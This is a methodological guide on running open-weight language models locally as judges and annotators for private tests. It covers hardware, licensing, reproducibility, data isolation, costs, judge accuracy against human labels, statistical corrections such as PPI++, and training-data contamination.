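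Memory limits the size of the model a team can run. Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, so a model with 31 billion parameters takes up 62 GB. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 16 GB, plus some overhead and space for the text it is processing, so it can fit on a 32 GB laptop. Quantization also changes the model's calculations slightly, so a team should validate the quantized version it will use.

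A team should read a model's license before downloading the weights. The license may restrict commercial use, require credit, or limit what users can do with the model's output. Limits on output matter if the team plans to train a classifier on the labels, because the license may restrict building competing models, as commercial providers' terms do. The team should save a copy of the license with the weights and check whether it allows them to be shared, in case the developer takes them down and another group wants to replicate the study.

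A team with many labeled examples may not need a model that writes text. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend comparing every annotator with RoBERTa, a small, older open-weight model that researchers fine-tune to output a category directly. It costs little to run and, with fixed settings, gives the same label each time.

### What to record

Another team cannot repeat the work from the model's name alone. Hilbig's paper gives most of the necessary details, which are shown here for his strongest local model.

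| Detail | Hilbig's setting |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned |
| Quantization | 4-bit, in the `q4_K_M` format |
| Serving software | Ollama 0.19.0 |
| Computer | Apple M2 Pro with 32 GB of memory, macOS 26.1 |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.1, at most 1,024 output tokens, thinking disabled |
| Request | One text at a time, with the answer in a fixed format |

Ollama, a program for downloading and running models on one's own computer, identifies each model by a tag, such as `gemma4:26b`. The maintainers of the model collection can later attach the same tag to a different file, so the team should also record a cryptographic hash of the weight file, along with where and when it downloaded the file. The hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes.

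The record should also include the complete prompt, the random seed and the context window, the maximum amount of text the software lets the model process at once. Judging prompts can be long, and some programs cut off part of any prompt that exceeds the window and keep running. The team should check that its longest prompt fits before the main run.

Researchers can save time by putting several items in one request, but this needs separate testing. With ten texts per prompt, Hilbig's local models typically ran 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast, with little change in average performance. But on one task, 72% of Gemma 4 26B's responses were unusable. Grading ten essays together also lets one essay affect the marks of the next.

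### Keeping the test on the machine

Running a model locally does not guarantee that the data stay there. The serving software may check for updates or send usage reports, and some programs offer models on their makers' servers alongside the local ones. The safest procedure is to prepare everything first and then cut the connection:

1. Download the weights and software on a machine that does not hold the test, and check the hash.
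2. Copy them to the grading machine and block all outgoing traffic, either by disconnecting it or with a firewall rule.
3. Set the model server to accept requests only from that machine.
4. Run an invented test item and check the firewall's log for attempts to reach the internet.
5. Load the real test, and save the results outside any folder that a cloud service copies automatically.

Step 4 also catches a script that still points to a commercial API. With the connection blocked, the script fails visibly before it can send a real item.

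### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. This removes deliberate randomness but leaves small differences caused by rounding.

Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change a total. On a machine that keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine first adds 0.4 and 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software version and how many requests the processor handles together. On a commercial server, that number depends on what other customers are doing.

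These differences usually have no effect. But if a judge gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.4501 and a score of 5 a probability of 0.4500, a rounding error can reverse their order. If the judge writes an explanation, one different word near the beginning can change everything that follows.

A team that runs the evaluator on its own computer can keep the weight file, software version, hardware and prompt the same between runs. It should also process one request at a time or use software whose arithmetic does not depend on how many requests are processed together. The evaluator should then give identical output at temperature zero, or at a higher temperature with a fixed seed. The team can check this by grading 100 items, restarting the program, grading them again and comparing the two output files character by character.

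Another laboratory using a different processor may still get slightly different results. Only keeping the evaluator's original outputs guarantees that readers can recompute the published figures. For new runs, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a looser standard, in which a replication succeeds if its result falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original average.

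In one task, three runs of Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The average is 0.5132 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so a replication should score between about 0.511 and 0.515, though three runs are too few to estimate this range precisely. Individual labels can also change between runs even when the F1 score doesn't, so the team should report how many labels changed and whether its final statistical estimates changed.

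### Outside hosts and routing services

Running an open-weight model on another company's server exposes the test just as using a commercial model does, and the host's terms determine whether it may store the data or train on them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera mention DeepInfra, which runs open-weight models for very small fees, as an alternative to renting a processor. This is sensible for public texts but not for a secret test.

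A hosted open-weight model may also not be a fixed snapshot. Michaelov and colleagues write that hosted open-weight models solve the problem of changing versions, but Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of the seven hosts they examined, Together AI, publicly stated the quantization of its models. Together AI served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights without stating the format. Groq also redirected requests for older Llama models to newer ones.

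Replicate was the exception. It identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps older ones available, so a researcher can return to exactly the same version. However, the researcher still has to send the test data to Replicate.

A routing service adds at least one more company, which receives each request and forwards it to one of several hosts, such as the cheapest or least busy. Over a judging run, copies of one reference answer could reach several hosts with different retention rules. A team that uses a router should restrict it to a single named host, turn off automatic switching to others, and read the terms of both the router and the host.

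A host's terms may restrict the evaluation itself. Abraham and Bucknall report that Together AI's terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking", and that six of the nine model providers they studied had clauses that ban or could discourage independent benchmarking.

A rented graphics processor falls between a host and a local machine. The team installs the model itself, so it doesn't need to send requests to another company's model service, but the rental company still owns the hardware and disks. A data agreement that forbids sharing may rule out a rented processor. A university's own computing cluster is often easier to get approved, although its administrators may be able to read the files.

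### Leaks through published prompts and logs

A team that grades a test in complete isolation can still leak it by publishing the judge's log, since each line may contain a complete judging request. If the team uploads the log to a public repository, web crawlers can collect it for any company's training data. This exposes the test more widely than sending requests to one provider whose contract bans training.

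Good scientific practice encourages researchers to publish their test materials. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) provides its test items, prompts, raw judge outputs and analysis scripts, so readers can check almost every step. Most of its items were built from two public question sets, HotpotQA and FinQA, so the source questions were already available. If the owners of a private exam did the same, they would make its questions public.

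Even without its column of reference answers, a log can leak test data, because judges often repeat the correct answer when they explain a verdict. Prompts printed in an appendix may include real test items as examples, and notebooks and error messages can contain complete requests.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend encrypting test data before release, and the same precaution suits judge logs. A crawler that collects an encrypted archive cannot read the test inside, even if people can easily get the password. If the test must stay secret from people too, the team can publish the prompt with blanks in place of the items, along with item numbers, scores and the analysis code. It can then let selected reviewers inspect the full log on a machine it controls.

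### What 5,000 judgments cost

Hilbig's figures allow a rough comparison for the example of ten systems and 500 items. He estimated that 16,425 classifications would cost about $71 with GPT-5.5 and about $4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, at OpenAI's list prices in May 2026. At the same rates, the example's 5,000 classifications would cost about $22 with GPT-5.5 and about $1.20 with GPT-5.4-nano. The times in the table are his median local times for a typical task of 500 items, multiplied by ten.

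The electricity figures assume the laptop draws 60 watts and power costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The rental figures use the range of $0.50 to $1.50 an hour that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report, and assume the rented processor is no faster than the laptop. It would probably be faster, which would make the rental cost lower than these figures.

| Evaluator | Time for 5,000 items | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|
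| GPT-5.5 through the API | About 1 to 2.5 hours | $22 |
| GPT-5.4-nano through the API | About 1 to 2.5 hours | $1.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B on a laptop | 4.8 hours | 6 cents of electricity |
| Gemma 4 26B on a laptop | 1.2 hours | 1 to 2 cents of electricity |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B on a laptop | 50 minutes | 1 cent of electricity |
| Gemma 4 31B on a rented processor | Up to 4.8 hours | Up to $2.40 to $7.25 |

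Qwen3-30B-A3B is fast because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, though the computer must hold all of them in memory.

These figures are for short classification answers. Reading an essay and explaining a verdict takes more work. If each judgment took four times as much, GPT-5.5 would cost about $86 and Gemma 4 31B would take 19 hours. OpenAI's discounted batch service would reduce GPT-5.5's price considerably. On a subset of Hilbig's tasks, 7,605 GPT-5.5 requests cost about $14, or roughly $9 per 5,000. But the batch service keeps the requests until the customer deletes them.

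Local grading is almost free for a team that already owns a suitable computer. A team that has to buy a $2,000 laptop would need about 93 runs of 5,000 short judgments to recover the price compared with using GPT-5.5, and well over 1,000 runs compared with using the cheaper model. Ten hours of staff time for installation and testing, at $40 an hour, would cost another $400, about 18 times the GPT-5.5 bill for one run. The saving alone therefore seldom justifies a new local set-up for a single small study, and for a few hundred texts, human labeling may be cheapest.

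## Testing whether the open-weight evaluator is accurate enough

Keeping test data on one's own machines is of little use if the judge running there grades answers incorrectly. The best open-weight evaluators are now nearly as accurate as commercial ones on many tasks, but the gap varies so much that a team has to measure it on its own data.

### How open-weight annotators compare

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, had 19 LLMs label up to 500 texts for each of 18 social science tasks, using instructions written for an earlier study. They scored the models on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the separate categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Over the 15 tasks in the main comparison, the best commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a median score of 66.9 out of 100. The best open-weight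 model, Gemma 4 31B, had 61.1. This gap of about six points is larger than the 1.5 points that Hilbig found on political science tasks, and it hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 80.4 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| Ideology of short passages | 64.6 | 63.2 | 64.8 |
| Politeness | 64.0 | 66.9 | 75.8 |
| Persuasion techniques | 53.9 | 72.4 | 52.0 |
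| Ideology of news media | 64.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Empathy in peer support | 25.2 | 27.1 | 71.6 |

A team that uses Gemma loses almost nothing when labeling misinformation but loses 18 points when labeling the ideology of news media. On empathy, both LLMs scored below the 33.3 that random labeling gets. The RoBERTa scores date from 2023 but are still higher than those of all 19 LLMs on 9 of the 17 tasks for which they exist. This supports Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's advice to compare every annotator with RoBERTa.

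An open-weight model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which texts need human review. On the median task, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of at least 90% for 82% of the texts and was correct on 66% of those. Claude Opus 5 gave that level of confidence for only 26% of the texts and was correct on 86% of those.

The probabilities a local model gives each label are a better guide. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) read these probabilities from an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, as it sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types. Its accuracy was 77.4% on all the messages but 94.5% on the half it labelled most confidently.

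### How open-weight judges compare

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI agents plan tasks, compared judges on 720 samples that people had already graded. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human verdict on 92.2% of them, and the best open-weight judge, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, agreed on 89.6%. Gemini's agreement fell to 80.8% when it had to grade without reference answers.

Withholding the answer key thus reduced accuracy more than four times as much as switching to the open-weight judge did. A team with a private test may get better grading from a local judge that can safely see the reference answers than from a commercial judge without them. But Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters and needs about 200 GB of memory even at 4 bits, and another large open-weight judge in the same comparison did much worse.

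Mid-sized models can handle simpler grading tasks. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found GPT-4o the best judge overall, but several models with 32 billion or more parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, agreed well with people on basic quality and security tasks. Local models had an advantage when judging harmful content, because commercial services sometimes refused or blocked the requests.

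Smaller judges are riskier. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two local judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100. The judges' scores correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.275 for Llama 3 8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5 7B, where 1 would be perfect. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Yet when Llama scored each answer three times, all three scores matched for 97% of the answers, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate.

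Tiwari's judges are old, and the answers came from a tiny model, so the correlations may not apply to other tests. The human graders also agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs.

A judge that gives the wrong scores may still rank systems correctly. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, several judges ranked 12 systems in nearly the same order as the main judge, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. Such agreement is enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but it doesn't support a claim that a system passes 60% of the test, and two systems with similar scores could be ranked in the wrong order.

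*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) used language models to grade translations from ordinary language into formal logic. The newest commercial models were the worst judges, and an open-weight Llama agreed best with people. The stricter judges marked down faithful paraphrases, which were more common in the output of commercial systems. Under those judges, fine-tuned open-weight systems appeared to lead the commercial ones, but the two groups tied when Llama was the judge.

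General reputation is therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and Zhou (2025) tested 54 LLMs on grading answers against a reference, and only 27 reached the top tier for agreement with people. Four of those agreed with the human graders more closely than the graders agreed with one another, which Han and Zhou say could mean that these judges are more reliable or that they oversimplify.

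### Where judges struggle most

Judges have trouble judging answers to problems they could not solve themselves. JudgeBench tests this by asking a judge to pick the better of two answers to a hard problem, so guessing scores about 50%. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B scored 63.1% on JudgeBench but 84.5% on RewardBench, another test of judges. The highest scores reported when JudgeBench came out were around 80%, so commercial judges also made many errors.

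Long agent transcripts are hard to judge because the judge has to find one mistake among many steps. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3-8B picked the same error step as human annotators in only 51% of transcripts.

In specialist fields, a commercial judge may not be accurate enough either. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) asked three frontier models to repeat comparisons that clinical specialists had made between AI systems. The models generally agreed with the specialists on the best system but not on the order of the others. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.267 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.200. Whichever model a team chooses to grade clinical answers, it needs specialists to check that model's judgments.

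Results were similar in German contract law, where Deußer and colleagues asked models which clauses in consumer contracts were void. At the usual cutoff of 50% probability, Qwen3.8-27B never identified a void clause, so its F1 was 0. Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, scored only 0.204.

Accuracy also falls in smaller languages. On reading comprehension in 122 language varieties, Jev averaged 86.7% and Qwen 77.8%. Jev's accuracy ranged from 97.2% in English to 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) had models check labels for names of people, places and other things in Luxembourgish text. On an agreement scale where 0 means no better than chance, GPT-5 scored 0.62, close to the 0.66 between human annotators, while the open-weight Gemma 3 27B scored around zero or below.

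Even GPT-5, which did well on average, rejected every human-approved sentence with a name in the "miscellaneous" category. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did the same.

### Models fine-tuned to judge

Developers can train a small model on example verdicts instead of prompting a general model to judge. The best-known open-weight judges of this kind are Prometheus, which Kim and colleagues released in 2023, and its successor Prometheus 2. Users supply their own rubric and a reference answer. With these, Prometheus's reported performance is comparable to GPT-4's, according to *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026). Prometheus 2 can also choose the better of two answers.

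Fine-tuning makes small judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared M-Prometheus, a later model with 3 billion parameters, with a general Qwen model of the same size. M-Prometheus scored 0.245 for instability when choosing between two answers, and the general model scored 0.530.

The improvement from fine-tuning often doesn't carry over to other tasks. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025) describes a small judge fine-tuned to grade answers about charts. It was much worse than its base model at grading descriptions of molecules. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that every judge tested lost some accuracy on questions not in its training data. Huang and colleagues, whose work Tiwari cites, concluded that fine-tuned judges are not a general substitute for GPT-4.

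A fine-tuned judge can also score almost perfectly on held-out examples without having learned to judge. *Auditing Failure Attribution* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and a smaller Qwen model to find the failing step in agent transcripts, and each found it in at least 310 of 311 held-out transcripts. But accuracy dropped by 31 to 99 percentage points when the transcripts continued further into the task, even though the failing step was the same. Without the agent's written reasoning, accuracy fell below 16%. The judges had learned to rely on how these particular transcripts were written.

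General models are usually a safer starting point than specialized judges. *JudgePanel* found that specialized judges, including two with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general models across four benchmarks. A fine-tuned judge makes most sense for a team that grades the same kind of question for years and can retest the judge whenever the questions or the systems change. Fine-tuning suits annotation better because the categories stay fixed, which helps explain why RoBERTa remains competitive.

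### Panels of several smaller judges

A team can also combine the verdicts of several small judges by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. Verga and colleagues introduced such panels in 2024. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that small judges from different model families can together track human ratings more closely than one large judge.

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. At least two of them are right with probability

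0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

so the panel is right about 90% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 80% of the time and the extra judges add nothing. Real panels fall somewhere in between. *Designing Open-Weight Judge Panels for Text Evaluation*, a description of work in progress, recommends choosing judges from different model families, because related models tend to share biases. It also recommends that no judge come from the same family as a system it grades.

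*Framing the Narrative* (2026) shows how much open-weight judges can disagree. Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout scored about 22,900 answers about political issues on a five-point scale. Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same score to 49% to 63% of the answers, and agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral in 61% to 72% of cases.

The disagreement also depended on which systems the judges were grading. Gemma and Command A agreed on which side the answer took for 73% of answers from the seven open-weight systems. Their overall rate of 66.5% implies that they agreed on only about half of the answers from the three commercial systems. A panel's average can hide this kind of disagreement, so a team should save each judge's scores.

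Secrecy favors a local panel, because three commercial judges from different companies would each receive the answer key.

### Checking an evaluator against people

Published comparisons can help a team choose two or three candidates, but only human labels on the team's own material show whether one is accurate enough. A sound check has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the answers that the judge will grade, from every system in the comparison. Picking only hard or disputed cases would distort the error rates.
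2. Have two people grade each answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or the system's name. A third person settles disagreements.
3. Measure how well the two people agree with each other, and how well the judge agrees with them, after correcting for chance.
4. Compare the judge with the settled human labels. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails.
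5. Repeat the fourth step for each system and each important subgroup, such as topic, language or answer length.

The graders should belong to the team or be bound by the same confidentiality rules, because putting private test items on a crowdsourcing platform also exposes the items. The team should tune its judging prompt on examples outside the validation sample, because tuning it on that sample will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

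Raw agreement can be misleading because two people who grade at random will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labeled whether 90 chatbot replies broke particular rules, with two people labeling each reply. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time. Chance would have produced about 54% agreement, so kappa was (0.867 − 0.54) / 0.46, or 0.71. Kappa between the human graders was 0.76, so on this task the judge was almost as good as another human grader.

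Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose two people grade 100 answers and each fails only two, but not the same two. They agree on 96 answers, yet chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Zhao and colleagues reported PABAK instead because their annotators gave most pairs in each group the same label. For two categories, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, or 0.92 in the example. But this high score doesn't show that the two people never agreed on a failing answer. Reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this problem.

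Small samples leave much uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. Suppose the team checks 200 answers, of which 120 are correct and 80 wrong. If the judge passes 108 of the correct ones and fails 64 of the wrong ones, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.80, but the 95% range for the specificity is roughly 0.71 to 0.89. If the 200 answers come equally from ten systems, there are only about eight wrong answers per system, far too few for the fifth step. A team with limited time should label more answers from the systems whose ranking matters most.

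The check applies only to the exact prompt tested, so a team that changes its prompt to remove a bias needs to test the judge again. Zhao and colleagues told judges to ignore citations so that they would stop favoring answers that merely looked well sourced. The bias disappeared, but with the strictest instructions the judges also rated answers as tied when people had found them clearly unequal. This happened with commercial judges and with two open-weight ones, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B.

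### Correcting a judged pass rate

Once the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the share of answers that the judge passes. That share includes correct answers that the judge rightly passed and wrong answers that it let through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

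Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to LLM judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 62% of a system's answers, the estimate is

(0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60

A better judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, would pass 61% of the same system's answers. The corrected estimate would again be 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60.

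The two raw rates look harmless because the judges' two kinds of error nearly cancel out at this pass rate, but they don't at others. The weaker judge would pass 34% of the answers from a system that is right 20% of the time, and 83% from one that is right 90% of the time. It shrinks every difference between systems to 70% of its true size, so a ten-point lead would appear as seven points.

Correcting the rate restores the difference but also magnifies random error. The variance due to the choice of test items is

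observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / [number of items × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²]

With *n* items, this is 0.481/*n* for the weaker judge and 0.329/*n* for the better one, so the weaker judge needs about 1.5 times as many items for the same precision. This comparison assumes the error rates are known exactly, which they never are, and uncertainty about them widens the margin further.

A judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1 is hardly better than guessing. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, so a small mistake in the error rates can change the estimate drastically. The team should find another judge or have people do the grading.

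### When a judge treats systems differently

The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose systems A and B are both right 60% of the time, but B writes its wrong answers more persuasively. The judge's specificity is 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B, while its sensitivity is 0.90 for both. The judge passes 62% of A's answers and 66% of B's, giving B a false lead of four points. If the team measures the error rates only on A and applies them to both systems, the corrected estimates are 60% for A and 65.7% for B, which increases the false lead to almost six points.

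*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case in real data. Two judges, including Gemma 4 31B, graded answers to biology questions by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Gemma 4's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 11.5 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 21.8 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded the true difference.

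Gemma 4's error rates were a clear warning against using a shared correction. Fiedler measures judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Gemma 4 scored 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. On mathematics questions the values were close, at 0.67 and 0.64, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into a 5.7-point gap.

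Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, and stating whether the correction used shared error rates. If the error rates clearly differ, the team should use separate rates for each system and make a more cautious claim. Separate rates require more human labels. Even with separate rates, the biology comparison was inconclusive, because the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −64 to +35 points.

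### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general way to combine a few human labels with many machine labels. In the simplest version, the team takes the judge's pass rate on all the answers and adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate in a labeled sample. For example, a judge might pass 62% of a system's answers overall. If it passes 63% of the sample and people pass 61%, the judge's rate is two points too high and the estimate is 60%.

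The same idea works for averages, regression results and other statistics, so it suits annotation as well as judging. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's overall pass rate − judge's pass rate in the sample)

PPI++ chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the judge is poor, λ falls toward zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone, whereas the older correction becomes unstable. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the older correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

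The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the methods applied to the earlier example. The calculations assume a true pass rate of 60%, 500 answers that only the judge has graded, and another 200 from the same system that both people and the judge have graded.

| Method | Weaker judge (0.90 and 0.80) | Better judge (0.95 and 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate | ±9.1 | ±6.5 |
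| 200 human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| PPI++ | ±5.4 | ±4.7 |

With the weaker judge, the team would do better to report the human labels alone than to use the older correction. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena data. Even with unlimited answers to judge, none of the seven judges they tested would have given a more precise corrected estimate than the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

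PPI++ is usually the better choice when the labeled sample is a random sample of the answers from the system under study. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI++ becomes biased if the labeled sample and the test have different pass rates, for instance because the team labeled answers to easier questions a year earlier. The older correction is still valid in that case if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

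PPI++ was also inaccurate on Fiedler's biology questions. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but with Gemma 4 as the judge it estimated the lead at 13.7 points when the true lead was 4.8.

### How the choice of annotator changes conclusions

Labeling errors matter most when they change the result of a study. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They collected 37 annotation tasks from published social science datasets and wrote 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 LLMs using several prompts.

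They counted a conclusion as wrong if the LLM's labels showed a significant effect that the human labels did not, or missed or reversed one that the human labels showed. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect.

| Annotator | Risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (commercial) | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.8% |
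| GPT-4o-mini (commercial) | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% |

The best open-weight models carried about the same risk of wrong conclusions as GPT-4o, and the risk was too high to ignore with either. Newer models label more accurately, so their risk is probably lower, but high accuracy alone did not remove it. On one task, some annotators with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when an annotator's errors, though few, are more frequent in one of the groups that the study compares.

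Researchers could also choose a model and prompt to get the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68% of those with a real effect, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their model and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried.

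Human labels reduced false positives the most. Analyzing just 100 human labels and no LLM labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and LLM labels were mixed without a correction. Two correction methods similar in purpose to prediction-powered inference brought false positives down to the expected level, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. A significant result after correction is therefore more trustworthy than a null one.

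The risk was highest for results close to the significance threshold of *p* = 0.05. A team with such a result can cheaply relabel the data with several open-weight annotators from different families. If the effect disappears under an annotator that agrees with the human labels equally well, the team should report that the finding depends on the annotator.

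## When the judge already knows the data or is related to the system

An evaluator that runs offline may still have been trained on the test data or be related to the system it grades.

### Annotators that remember the labels

Researchers usually measure an annotator's accuracy on datasets that other teams labeled and published. A model trained on those labels can repeat them, so its score overstates how well it will label new texts. Several of the 34 tasks in Hilbig's comparison came from public datasets, and he writes that he cannot rule out that the models had trained on them. The small gap he found between open-weight and commercial models may therefore differ on unpublished material.

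Li and Flanigan (2023) found in *Task Contamination* that, after allowing for difficulty, GPT-3 models and several open models did better on datasets released before the models' training data were collected than on later ones. *LLMs in the Loop* (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the dataset that individual records came from, using datasets of text with labeled names. It was right for 94% of the records from CoNLL-2003 and 81% of those from WikiANN, but only 4% of those from MasakhaNER 2.0. Naming the source is weaker evidence of contamination than recalling the labels, because a model might recognize a well-known dataset by its style.

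Stronger evidence comes from a biomedical task. Research groups name their data columns differently, and the annotator has to match each column to a standard field in a public dictionary called GDC. In *MetaHarmonizer*, Li, Dhal and colleagues (2026) asked five LLMs for the standard field names without showing them the dictionary, and three of the models reproduced 80% to 100% of the names. LLMs had appeared to beat specialized software on this benchmark, but they lost their lead when the researchers reworded the columns and renamed the standard fields. However, the researchers had built the specialized software, and the new names may also have removed useful clues about what the fields meant.

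An annotator can also rely on what it already associates with a label and ignore the codebook. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by swapping the definitions in three political science codebooks, so that a label such as "rally" might have another category's definition. An annotator that follows the codebook should change its answers to match. On news reports of protests, the open-weight Mistral 7B followed the new definitions for 11% of texts and kept the original labels for 56%. On sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%.

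Those results show that high accuracy on the original labels is poor evidence that a model will apply a revised codebook. They don't prove that the model memorized the datasets, since any model would have learned the ordinary meaning of "rally". Fine-tuning made the models keep the original labels more often in all six combinations of model and dataset. Labeled examples that matched the new definitions helped much more.

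Memorized facts can produce labels that are true but wrong for the task. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models short texts about people with famous names. One text said only that the person had joined a choir, so the correct label for occupation was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used an invented one. Checking the labels against outside facts would not reveal the problem, because 98.6% of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity. Replacing names with a placeholder removed the effect but made gender harder to label.

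A model can score well without recalling the test data. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used LLMs to infer American voters' race from their names. Accuracy was 84.5% for people who had registered by 2010 and 81.8% for people who first registered in 2025, after the model's training data was collected. The difference was within sampling error.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used corrected labels to test whether models had memorized the answers to a task in which they choose the right dictionary meaning of a word. A model that had memorized the old labels would repeat them and lose points wherever a label had been corrected. The paper found that the models' answers reflected skill more than memorization, though it describes this as "evidence, not proof".

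### Leaks in tests of judges

RewardBench, on which Llama 3.3 70B did much better than on JudgeBench, has had similar problems. It tests both LLM judges and reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced a set of reward models, reported that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. The developers removed most of the overlap and retrained the models, and the scores went up. So overlap doesn't always inflate a score, perhaps because the training data can share a prompt with the test without including the answer that the test counts as better.

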